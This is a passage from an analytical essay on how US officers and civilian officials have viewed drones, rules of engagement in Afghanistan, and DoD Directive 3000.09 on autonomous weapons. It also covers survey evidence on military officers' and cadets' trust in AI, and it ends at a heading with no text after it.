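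Jon Askonas and Colby Howard suggested in War on the Rocks that these attitudes came from ignorance. If so, experience should have changed them. The average respondent had used drones for only 20 percent of the strikes they had controlled. Those above the average liked drones slightly more, but the p-value was 0.308, meaning a gap at least that large would appear about 31 percent of the time even if experience made no difference. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. Respondents who had more contact with drone pilots also liked drones more, by a larger margin, with a p-value of about 0.11. These results leave the question open, because so few respondents had much experience that a modest effect could easily go undetected.

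In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), some of them senior Predator and Reaper pilots, objected strongly to the survey. They pointed out that it mixed certified controllers with observers who are not allowed to direct an aircraft's weapons, and that it did not identify special operations troops, who had used drones most. About half of the Marine controllers were also crew from piloted aircraft, so they were hardly neutral.

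They also cited what controllers had done in the fight for Sirte, in Libya, where more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at serious risk. Some landed within 25 meters of those troops. The Reaper's small missile suited street fighting, where a fighter jet's bomb might have killed troops on both sides.

Those strikes prove that controllers were willing to use drones, but not that they preferred them, because a controller uses whatever aircraft is overhead with a suitable weapon. The battle for Sirte also came in 2016, after the survey had ended, so the survey may have been accurate about attitudes in 2014 but out of date by the time people debated it.

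Both sides were discussing aircraft flown by people, not machines that make decisions. Anderson and colleagues stressed that a controller talks by radio to a Reaper pilot just as to a fighter pilot. The respondents' distrust was partly of a person too far away to share their danger, and partly of the camera, which shows sharp video of a small area and little of what surrounds it. A reply published by CNAS (2018), a Washington research group, treated this as an engineering problem that better drones could solve. An autonomous drone might see more than a Reaper's crew does, but it would have even less at stake.

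### Distrust or careers?

The military may have been reluctant to use drones because officers distrusted the machines or because pilots were protecting their careers. If distrust was the main cause, resistance should have been strongest among the people whose lives depended on the drones, and weaker for surveillance than for strikes. If careers mattered more, resistance should have been strongest in a service run by pilots, extended to unarmed drones, and eased once pilots felt their jobs were secure.

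The Air Force's record fits the career explanation better. Gates's complaint was about surveillance aircraft, which posed no risk of shooting the wrong person, and commanders in the war zones wanted more of them. The condition Shanahan described was meant to protect crewed flying. The Air Force also insisted at first on using trained pilots for its drones, while the Army let enlisted soldiers fly a similar aircraft. That choice worsened the shortage of crews, so the Air Force had partly created the practical problem it used as an excuse. Under Schwartz, it began training officers who had never flown a crewed aircraft.

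Distrust explains the controllers' reluctance better than protecting a career does. Apart from those Marines, they had no flying careers to protect, and they were most wary when a mistake could kill them. Distrust also explains some of the caution of 2001, when the missile clearly needed work. But Jumper, a fighter pilot, was fixing the missile then, and neither explanation of reluctance fits him.

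The services' motives may have been broader than careers. In their 2025 book, also called *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald argue that the services bought drones that fit their view of their own purpose. A Hoover Institution summary lists two other influences. Many officials believed that technology was about to transform war, and many believed that the public would not tolerate American deaths. After 2001, the second belief favored slow, remotely piloted aircraft over the long-range strike systems that those who expected a transformation had wanted.

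The book argues that the Air Force, a service run by pilots, bought so many drones because it worried about its standing as an independent service and wanted to control the mission. Wes Hutto, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, found the account of identity useful but was less convinced that individual champions drove the process, because wars kept deciding which of their ideas succeeded. Robert Coventry's 2026 review in Studies in Intelligence, a CIA journal, made the more damaging point that the book says almost nothing about the CIA, which did much to develop the Predator and had no fighter pilots to defend. Comparing the CIA with the Air Force would have been the obvious test of the book's theory.

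Even so, Tenet's hesitation in 2001 suggests that an organization can hold back without any pilots' careers at stake. He hesitated because he did not think the head of an intelligence agency should order the shot.

### Strike approval under Obama

Obama used drones far more often than Bush had. By the government's count, the United States carried out 473 counterterrorism strikes outside its main war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015, most of them with drones. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama personally approved the names of people to attack in Yemen and Somalia.

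In May 2013 President Obama set out the procedure for approving targets in the Presidential Policy Guidance. The military or the CIA nominated a target, and lawyers and officials from several agencies reviewed the nomination. If senior officials agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve it after notifying the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided.

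| | 2013 guidance | Ordinary battlefield authority |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Outside areas of active hostilities, as in Yemen | Areas of active hostilities, as in Afghanistan |
| Lawful target for killing | Someone who poses a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and whom nobody can feasibly capture | A member of a declared hostile force, or anyone committing or about to commit a hostile act |
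| Identification | Near certainty that the target is present | Reasonable certainty |
| Civilians | Near certainty that none will be killed or injured | Expected harm must not be excessive, though the rules of engagement may be stricter |
| Approval | Agency head after review in Washington, or the president | A military commander |
| Firing | Drone crew | Drone crew |

Suppose a crew finds a known bomb maker in a truck with a child in the passenger seat. Under the guidance, the crew would have to wait, however dangerous the bomb maker was, unless the president made an exception. In Afghanistan, the law would let a commander weigh the attack's value against the harm to the child, although the rules of engagement there, which changed several times, might also forbid the strike. The drone and its crew could be the same in either case. The guidance limited the commander, not the weapon's software.

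Outside critics doubted that strikes met the standard. The government estimated that its 473 strikes had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, and independent groups estimated several times as many. Most of those strikes came before the guidance, so the totals are weak evidence of whether it worked.

Drones also drew civilians into details they usually left to officers. Schulman's *Weird Birds* (2018) draws on her time at the Pentagon and the White House and on interviews with advisers to senior officials, mostly from Obama's administration. She writes that an official who proposed moving an F-35 or a special operations team to another region would have seemed out of place at a National Security Council meeting, but people practically expected someone to propose a drone. She recalls one fierce argument over whether public perception of drones, rather than their capabilities, made them "special"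 enough to need their own policies.

Obama, like Albright in the 1990s, was ready to use force, but in small amounts and under tight restrictions. Drones made this practical because they could watch a house for days while officials thousands of miles away decided what to do.

### Easier to start, easier to stop

Critics feared that drones, like cruise missiles, would make presidents too willing to fight. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, put the argument in terms of bargaining. Two countries can avoid a war if there is a deal that both prefer to fighting, and the less a country expects to lose in a war, the fewer such deals there are.

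Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries dispute something worth 100 points, that the first would win a war over it 60 percent of the time, and that fighting would bring each of them losses worth 20. The first should accept any deal worth more than 40 points to it (60 − 20), and the second should be willing to concede up to 80 (60 + 20). If drones cut the first country's losses to 5, it will hold out for at least 55, which rules out the deals between 40 and 55. But Walsh and Schulzke note that accurate drones also increase the enemy's losses. If the second country's losses rise from 20 to 35, it will concede up to 95, and the range of possible deals will be as wide as before but less favorable to it.

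They ran survey experiments to see how American voters react, varying the weapon in a story about using force, and concluded that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support. Schulman reviews other experiments with similar results. Schneider and Macdonald found that Americans preferred drone strikes to crewed ones, but this did not necessarily make them more willing to use force overall. People preferred a crewed aircraft when a strike carried a high risk to civilians.

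In another experiment, Walsh gave groups different accounts of how precise a planned strike would be, then told them all that it had killed the same number of civilians. Those who had expected more precision felt more regret and less satisfaction. A president who promises precise strikes may therefore face more public disapproval for each mistake.

Drones may also make a crisis easier to contain. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald found that both American experts and the American public were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into contested airspace, but less inclined to escalate if someone shot it down. The difference was much smaller among Indian respondents. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the same idea in wargames where some teams of national security professionals lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft. The teams that lost a drone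 retaliated less, which he called "remote-controlled restraint".

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump behaved much like those teams. Although he was widely seen as willing to threaten Iran, he called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The two effects work in opposite directions. If drones led a country to fly four times as many risky missions but cut the chance of escalation on each to a fifth, the expected number of escalations would fall by 20 percent. If drones only halved that chance, the expected number would double. The experiments measure reactions to a single incident, so they cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

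### Warnings from retired commanders

Several retired officers thought presidents had come to rely too much on drones. General Stanley McChrystal, who had led special operations forces in Iraq and later commanded the war in Afghanistan, told Reuters in January 2013 that drone strikes were "hated on a visceral level", even by people who had never seen one. He worried that they made Americans look arrogant. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former head of Pacific Command and director of national intelligence, argued in the New York Times in 2011 that the United States should strike in Pakistan only with its government's agreement. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned in 2013 that a country trying to kill its way to a solution would anger people however precise its strikes were.

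These warnings deserve some weight because the men who gave them knew the weapon well. McChrystal's forces had depended on drones to find insurgents, and he did not want to give them up. But all three spoke after leaving uniform, when they had less to lose by disagreeing and were no longer responsible for preventing the next attack. They were also criticizing where and how often the United States used force, which cautious officers had long done, and people were already making the decision to fire.

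## Rules of engagement in Afghanistan and after, 2009 to 2020

McChrystal had acted on a similar worry years before he warned about drones. In the summer of 2009, weeks after taking command in Afghanistan, he ordered his troops to use less air power around homes. Members of Congress from both parties objected, as did many of the soldiers and Marines who had to follow the order. Among disputes from 1945 to 2009, this one most clearly shows a senior commander tightening the limits on force while hawkish politicians asked for looser ones.

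### McChrystal's directive

On May 4, 2009, American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province during a long firefight with the Taliban. At least 26 civilians died, and Afghan officials counted many more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), Central Command's inquiry found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first unless troops faced a direct or imminent threat.

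McChrystal took command in June and issued a tactical directive at the start of July. Garamone (2009) explained in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* that commanders now had to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. If Taliban fighters ran into a family compound, troops could pull back and wait for them to come out. Only Afghan forces could search Afghan homes, and foreign troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defense. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the aim was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun. Commanders could still protect soldiers in direct combat.

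McChrystal's main reason was military. He warned against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians and turning the population against the foreign troops. In guidance that August, he argued that killing two insurgents out of ten may leave twenty rather than eight, because the dead men's relatives want revenge. He also had political reasons, since Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, had complained about civilian deaths for years.

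The directive restricted officers' decisions but put no limit on the weapon. Johnson's target approvals had restricted officers' decisions in a similar way in Vietnam, but this time a general imposed the restriction on his own subordinates.

### Complaints from the field

Troops who disliked the directive thought it put them at greater risk to protect Afghan civilians. The Associated Press (2010) described their complaints as widespread. One noncommissioned officer wrote to the columnist George Will that his unit had come under mortar fire at night and asked for an illumination round, an artillery shell that lights up the ground, but was refused because the shell might cause collateral damage. Only the empty canister falls to earth, and the soldier thought it was about as likely to hit someone as lightning was. On another mission, a bomb wounded members of the unit, and two suspicious men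 ran into a house. The Americans could not search it by themselves, and the Afghan police refused to, saying the people inside were "good people".

Junior officers had similar stories. In September 2009 Captain William Swenson, an Army adviser, was ambushed in the Ganjgal valley and called repeatedly for artillery and aircraft. Officers at a command post miles away refused or delayed much of this support. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later. Swenson criticized the rules and the second-guessing that came with them. Military investigators instead blamed negligent leadership at the command post, because the directive allowed fire support for troops in that much danger. Pete Hegseth, who had been a junior officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, later campaigned against restrictive rules as defense secretary.

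### Objections in Congress

Within months, Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, asked the Pentagon to review the rules. She said she was "troubled if we are putting our troops at greater risk" by going to such extremes to avoid Afghan casualties. Newser, summarizing the Washington Post, listed the Democrats Mark Begich and Carl Levin among the senators who shared her concern.

More politicians raised concerns about the rules in June 2010, when General David Petraeus came before the Senate Armed Services Committee for confirmation as the next commander in Afghanistan. The transcript, *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010), shows that Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said "we should never have rules that put our troops in danger" in the hope that those rules would win hearts and minds. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, thought the rules on air support affected whether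 people believed the United States was "in this to win". He also asked about the B-1 bomber, which has a base in his state.

Wicker and Thune were elected hawks who wanted fewer restrictions and disliked President Obama's plan to begin withdrawing troops in July 2011. Other critics don't fit the label. Jim Webb, a Virginia Democrat who had led Marines in Vietnam, doubted that the war could produce a stable Afghan government, yet he said there were no circumstances in which the United States should put its people "unreasonably at risk". Gelpi and Feaver found the same combination among veterans, who were reluctant to use force but wanted few limits on it once it was used. Representative Walter Jones, a North Carolina Republican, read the sergeant's complaints aloud in the House on the day of the hearing, according to the Congressional Record's *An NCO Recognizes a Flawed Afghanistan Strategy*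 (2010). He and two colleagues had asked for classified hearings on the rules, but Jones also wanted a timetable for leaving Afghanistan.

In May 2011 the House voted 260 to 160 for an amendment by John Mica, a Florida Republican. It would have required rules of engagement that fully protected the right of troops in hostile areas to "proactively defend themselves", according to *H.R. 1540 Floor Amendment Order*, a list of votes on that year's defense bill. In the House debate, the Democrat Adam Smith said there could be "no more blatant micromanaging" than for Congress to write rules for the field. Another member shared Mica's aim but urged colleagues to vote no. Smith had a point, because the amendment would have given sergeants and captains more freedom by limiting the rules their generals could set.

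### Petraeus keeps the rules

Obama had dismissed McChrystal that June over disparaging remarks about administration officials, and critics of the directive hoped Petraeus would drop it. Petraeus told the senators that the rules were "fundamentally sound". He thought they were being applied unevenly, with leaders at some levels making the process more bureaucratic or restrictive than necessary. According to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*, American officials also said that some troops had avoided calling for air strikes even when a strike was appropriate.

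Modest caution at each level of command can add up to a severe rule. If four levels must approve a request, and each wrongly refuses one in ten of the proper requests it receives, only 0.9⁴ of proper requests, about 66 percent, will get through. Officers also had more reason to refuse than to approve, because they could expect an investigation if they approved a strike that killed a family, but usually not if they refused a request. Ganjgal was an exception, since refusals there were investigated.

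Petraeus forbade subordinates to tighten his directive without his approval, although American commanders are normally free to tighten the rules they are given. But his directive still restrained the use of force. Its unclassified parts, in *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) from ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, required the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present. If the commander could not assess the risk, the strike was prohibited, with two secret exceptions that concerned danger to friendly troops.

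Journalists disagreed about whether Petraeus had tightened or loosened McChrystal's orders. Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) described him as "doubling down" on them, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* said he had relaxed them slightly. Tad Oelstrom, a retired Air Force general, told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference". All three readings are defensible, because the rule on civilians was at least as strict as before, but troops now had some protection from officers who made it stricter still.

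General John Allen, who followed Petraeus, issued his own version in November 2011 and again stressed preventing civilian casualties. Three commanders in a row therefore restrained their subordinates because they believed it would help win the war. They were still willing to kill insurgents. Petraeus told the Senate with some pride that his troops and their Afghan partners had killed or captured more than 130 middle- and upper-level leaders since the beginning of April.

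### Did restraint cost American lives?

In the summer of 2009, civilian deaths fell sharply but American military casualties more than doubled, according to Newser. The rise in casualties was the critics' best figure, but casualties would have risen steeply under any rules. American forces in Afghanistan nearly doubled between January and late summer, and passed three times their early-2009 level the next year. On the day NATO announced the directive, thousands of Marines also began an offensive in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces.

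Homemade bombs also caused more of the deaths than firefights did, and withholding an air strike does not directly cause a bombing. But the Washington Times (2013), relying on troops' accounts, argued that every Taliban fighter who escaped was free to attack Americans later, and such a fighter might well bury the next bomb. The sergeant's story about the two men in the house is an example.

The rules very probably led to the deaths of some troops, since a unit without air support in a hard fight is in more danger. Whether they increased deaths overall depends on how many attacks they prevented. This cannot be determined from casualty totals, because nobody knows how many Americans would have died in the same year under the old rules.

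### Six more attacks

McChrystal's arithmetic about relatives was a guess when he wrote it. A year later, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested it with military records in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. Their data covered about 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes between insurgents and American or NATO forces (PRI, 2013). Joseph Felter was an Army colonel who led an advisory team under McChrystal and Petraeus, so he was not a disinterested outsider.

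Violent districts have both more civilian deaths and more attacks, whether or not the deaths cause the attacks. The researchers therefore matched districts with similar past trends in violence and compared what happened after foreign forces harmed civilians in one but not the other. On average, an incident led to six more clashes.

They also used the timing and place of the attacks to work out why, as Condra and colleagues explain:

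- If civilians had stopped giving foreign troops information, attacks should have risen quickly.
- If Taliban propaganda had spread the anger, attacks should have risen in other districts too.
- If people wanted revenge for their own neighbors or relatives, attacks should have risen nearby and over a longer period.

Only the last pattern appeared. This supports McChrystal's point about relatives better than the military's worry that the Taliban would exploit such deaths in propaganda. But a study of attacks cannot measure how the deaths affected Karzai's government or support for the war abroad.

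The same method found no similar reaction in Iraq, but later research made the contrast less sharp. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2017) cites a 2012 study by Condra and Shapiro in which insurgent violence in Iraq rose after Coalition forces caused civilian casualties and fell after insurgents caused them. The 2017 article also used declassified records of tips from Iraqis and found that the Coalition received fewer tips after it killed civilians. It mentions contrary evidence from Chechnya, where the political scientist Jason Lyall found that shelled villages produced fewer attacks afterward. The revenge effect is thus reasonably well supported for Afghanistan, but a commander could not count on it in every war.

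The study also helps explain why generals and sergeants disagreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules prevent ten incidents in which civilians are hurt, and that each would have led to six clashes. That makes 60 fewer clashes, and if one clash in 30 kills an American, the rules prevent two American deaths. If one soldier dies because the rules limited air support, they still save one life overall, but if three die that way, the rules cause one more death than they prevent.

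When a rule denies a platoon an airstrike it needs, the platoon suffers immediately, and everyone in it knows why. Soldiers who survive because the rule prevented an attack don't know that it saved them. Unlike a lieutenant under fire, a general responsible for the whole war has reason to weigh both effects.

### The end of the proximity rule

The next major change removed a limit set in Washington. After NATO's combat mission ended in 2014, American aircraft generally could not attack Taliban fighters unless the fighters were close to Afghan troops or their American advisers. In August 2017 President Trump announced a new strategy that would "expand authorities" for American forces to go after militants. On October 3 Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Senate that the proximity requirement was gone, along with other restrictions that "did not allow us to employ the air power fully" (Military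 Times, 2017). He was also sending advisers to smaller Afghan units.

Commanders could now strike a Taliban camp far from any friendly soldier. Aircraft could attack militants for belonging to the Taliban, as they already could with the Islamic State, according to News Sniffer's *Mattis Discloses Part of Afghanistan Battle Plan*. Trump had also let Mattis decide how many troops to send.

Mattis was an appointee by then, but he had been a Marine general and had run Central Command from 2010 to 2013, while Petraeus's and Allen's directives were in force. He could consistently oversee those rules and later abolish the proximity rule, because a ban on bombing a house full of civilians might win support in the village, whereas the proximity rule mainly gave the Taliban places to gather undisturbed. A president who wanted fewer limits and a former commander agreed on abolishing the proximity rule,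 so the episode is poor evidence of a split between hawks and officers.

### Civilian casualties from the air

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilians killed or injured from the air and estimated which forces were responsible. The United States was the only foreign country known to be carrying out air strikes there. The figures below come from the Afghanistan Analysts Network for 2017, PBS and Common Dreams (2019) for 2018, and The Defense Post for 2019.

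| Period | Killed or injured from the air | Attributed to international forces | Monthly average for international forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2017 | 466 | 38%, or about 177 | 20 |
| All of 2018 | More than 1,000 | 632 | 53 |
| January to June 2019 | 519 | 83%, or about 431 | 72 |

The monthly average more than tripled, and in 2018 the air war killed or injured over a thousand civilians for the first time since the UN began systematic counts in 2009. But the effect of the rule change is hard to isolate. Before Mattis testified, civilian casualties from the air war were already 52 percent higher in the first nine months of 2017 than in the same months of 2016. Army Times (2018) reported that the increase for all of 2017 was only 7 percent, so the last three months, just after the change, must have had fewer casualties than the same months of 2016.

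An American military spokesman pointed out that aircraft had dropped 300 percent more weapons in 2017. Casualties rose 7 percent, so casualties per weapon fell by about 73 percent. This figure is rough because the casualty count includes people harmed by the Afghan air force, but the weapon count excludes the weapons that force dropped. Still, it is evidence against the idea that looser rules immediately made pilots careless.

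Bombing and civilian casualties both rose in 2018. By the Air Force's count, American forces released about 7,400 weapons that year, two thirds more than the 4,400 or so in 2017. They released 746 in July alone, the most in any month since November 2010, according to The Defense Post (2018). The 632 civilian casualties from the air in 2018 were more than two and a half times the 246 of every kind that international forces caused in 2017, according to *Nine Per Cent Reduction in Civilian Casualties in 2017*. More bombing accounts for much of that increase, but each weapon also seems to have harmed about 50 percent more civilians.

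The proximity rule would have prevented some of the extra bombing, so changing it probably contributed to the increase. However, the UN mission was particularly worried about strikes in support of Afghan troops, and the old rule would have allowed many of those. Trump had also sent more troops, and the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was winding down, which freed aircraft for Afghanistan.

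After the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, its aircraft again struck mainly to defend Afghan troops under attack, and civilian casualties from American strikes fell steeply. The Taliban had mostly stopped attacking American forces by then, so the fall, like the earlier rise, does not clearly show the effect of the rules.

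## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and officers' attitudes, 2012 to 2026

Civilian officials in the Defense Department's policy office wrote Directive 3000.09, which limits autonomy in weapons, and Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012. The same office produced the 2023 version, which Kathleen Hicks signed when she held Carter's old job. Both signers were civilian appointees of Democratic presidents, so the directive is poor evidence that commanders wanted such a rule. Generals' public statements about human control and surveys of officers and cadets are better evidence.

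### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers guided weapons that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided bombs, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides to the target, for example with a laser.

Some of the weapons it does cover can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous defenses that an operator supervises and that protect a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, from attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. They may select only equipment as targets, such as missiles or aircraft.
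- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as a radar jammer does.

The Pentagon's ordinary testing and purchasing rules still apply to these weapons. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fit the second exemption, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

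The first exemption, for semi-autonomous weapons, covers even some missiles that find their targets after launch. These "fire and forget" missiles qualify if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A missile's category therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. It is semi-autonomous if fired at a tank column that someone has just seen, but probably not if fired into a valley where there may be tanks.

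### Two reviews and a waiver

Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols an area and attacks any military truck it finds. No exemption covers it, so the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the project before formal development begins. Before the Army can field the drone, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

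| What the reviewers check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Control of the attack | The drone will finish within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions | Tests have assessed its reliability in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures |
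| Correcting mistakes | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to fix unintended behavior |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The testers must look for unexpected behavior and assume that the enemy will adapt. If engineers change the software, they have to check that its safety features still work. The drone needs a new senior review if its software, targets, missions or surroundings change enough to take it outside the original approval. The Army might need one, for example, to move the drone from open desert to a city.

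The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no number for how often the drone may attack the wrong truck, so the reviewers have to decide whether Δp is small enough in the earlier inequality comparing speed with the risk of error.

Civilians cast two of the three votes at each stage, and an officer who commands no forces casts the third. The combatant commanders who would send the drone out have no vote, although they can pass their needs up through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

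In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The services must still have lawyers review a new weapon, but a single political appointee could let an autonomous weapon skip both senior reviews without amending the directive.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The services may have had little interest in such weapons, or they may have designed their projects to fit the exemptions. By 2023 officials were refusing to discuss whether any particular weapon had been reviewed. If the vice chairman and the civilian reviewers have ever disagreed about a weapon, their votes would be some of the best evidence of how commanders and civilians differ over human control,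 but those votes aren't public.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the two-stage review. It added the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also transferred the chairman's vote to the vice chairman.

A new working group advises on whether a weapon needs review and helps prepare the cases. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had studied leaders' military service, then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive and described the group to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house". The Joint Staff holds four of the group's ten seats, including one for the chairman's lawyer, and no combatant command has a seat.

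Other changes loosened the rules a little. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered bases and crewed vehicles, while the new one also covers drones and allows the weapon to sit some distance from the base it protects. The 2012 text separately barred armed drones that lost their radio link from picking new targets by themselves. The new text drops this rule, although a semi-autonomous drone may still attack only targets that an operator has selected.

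None of this much changed the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which was still in place when President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

### Selva and Murray

General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the best-known military defense of human control at a Senate hearing in July 2017. When Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked him about the directive, Selva said it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life, and he warned against unleashing robots that people did not know how to control. He wanted to keep the existing restriction, but he also thought the United States should study autonomous weapons, if only to find the weaknesses in an enemy's.

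Like Admiral Bradley's speech in 2026, this statement was not risky, because the directive was current policy and the civilians above him had not proposed to drop it. He also described a firmer restriction than the one in the directive, which does not ban autonomous weapons.

In 2021, by contrast, General John Murray was not sure that a person could keep up with an attack by a swarm of drones. Murray led Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's future equipment. He said a person might have to make the first decision to fire, but he asked whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions in such an attack, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary.

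Suppose a hundred drones approach a base at 60 miles an hour and the defenders detect them two miles away, which leaves 120 seconds. If an operator needs four seconds to approve each shot, one operator can approve only 30 shots before the drones arrive. Four operators could just manage to approve a shot at every drone if none of them hesitated or approved the same target twice.

It could also require fewer approvals. Under the directive's rule on target groups, one decision might cover the whole swarm and keep the weapon in the semi-autonomous category. If even that took too long, the exemption for supervised defenses would apply. So Murray was mostly describing something the directive already allowed.

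Selva objected to machines deciding to kill people, and Murray was talking about defending against a swarm of machines, so the two generals may not have disagreed. But Murray's argument is hard to confine to defense. If a hundred American drones go looking for a hundred enemy trucks with drivers inside, the drones' operators will have the same trouble keeping up.

Neither man was an operational commander when he spoke.

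### What officers at the war colleges trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, tested some of these attitudes in an experiment in October 2023. He surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where experienced officers, many of them future generals and admirals, prepare for senior posts. He wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that his sample was nearly a hundred officers, whom he chose because he could reach them.

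Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's accuracy and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected trust without asking officers to explain their ratings. The averages below come from Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026).

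| Feature of the AI | Average trust, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A person keeps some control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| American regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers preferred some human control, and the difference was statistically clear but not very large. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, and average trust in fully autonomous AI was still above the neutral point of 0.5. Trust fell further when the autonomous technology was used for strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system without a human to hold accountable, a demanding standard, but the officer might accept a system that met it.

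Raising the number of civilian deaths in the scenarios from almost none to a thousand or more lowered the officers' trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. This comparison somewhat understates the importance of autonomy, because few commanders would trust anything that killed so many civilians. Even so, it suggests that the officers judged AI largely by what it would do. One wrote that civilian casualties were acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

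The officers also trusted regulated AI more than unregulated AI. International rules raised trust by about as much as full autonomy lowered it. These rules applied to a technology, and so differed from the limits on commanders that generals have often resented. Officers who supported congressional approval of military AI also seemed to trust the technology more, though the evidence was weak. Lushenko suggests that approval from above may protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. An officer might therefore favor regulation without being especially worried about the weapon.

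It made no clear difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. This counts against the argument that officers will give up human control once their enemies do, although reading that China has a weapon is much less frightening than facing it.

The officers read only about a "new AI-enabled military technology", so some may have pictured an armed robot and others a planning program. Lushenko earlier described the experiment as a test of trust in machines on the battlefield, but the 2026 article describes it as a test of trust in AI that advises on strategy.

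The officers also reported their trust in an imaginary system, and trust may not predict use. An officer who distrusts a weapon may use it anyway because nothing else is available, as the air controllers at Sirte may have done with drones. An officer may also trust a weapon but refuse to risk a career on it.

### Australian cadets

Researchers have found it easier to survey cadets than senior officers. In early 2019, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They described four levels of autonomy and asked whether the cadets would deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission.

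Three percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot that a person controlled completely. The share rose to 6 percent when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions. When it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area, 51.7 percent were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it. Galliott and Wyatt call this third kind of robot semi-autonomous, but if it chose its own targets within the area, it would be autonomous under the American directive.

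Willingness fell again for the fourth robot, which could use force independently. In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, 41.9 percent of Navy trainees, 48.2 percent of Army trainees and 50 percent of Air Force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it. About 13 percent of all trainees were fully willing. Weighted by the size of each group, the unwilling share comes to about 47 percent, slightly less than the majority that Galliott and Wyatt describe in their text.

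The question was also about going to war beside the robot, so a cadet might have said no for fear of being shot by it, a danger that a general ordering it forward from a headquarters does not face. When the cadets rated the possible benefits of autonomous systems, between 83 and 89 percent said it was important to reduce harm to Australian troops, to allies and to civilians. Only about a quarter said lower costs were important, and fewer than 12 percent said the same about reducing harm to enemy fighters.

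American evidence suggests that cadets think differently about AI from the commanders they may become. In November 2023 Lushenko gave his experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers had, he wrote for the Modern War Institute. They were also more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, especially if it helped the mission. These attitudes may partly fade with experience, or the cadets may keep them and become generals who trust AI more than today's generals do.

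### Finnish staff officers

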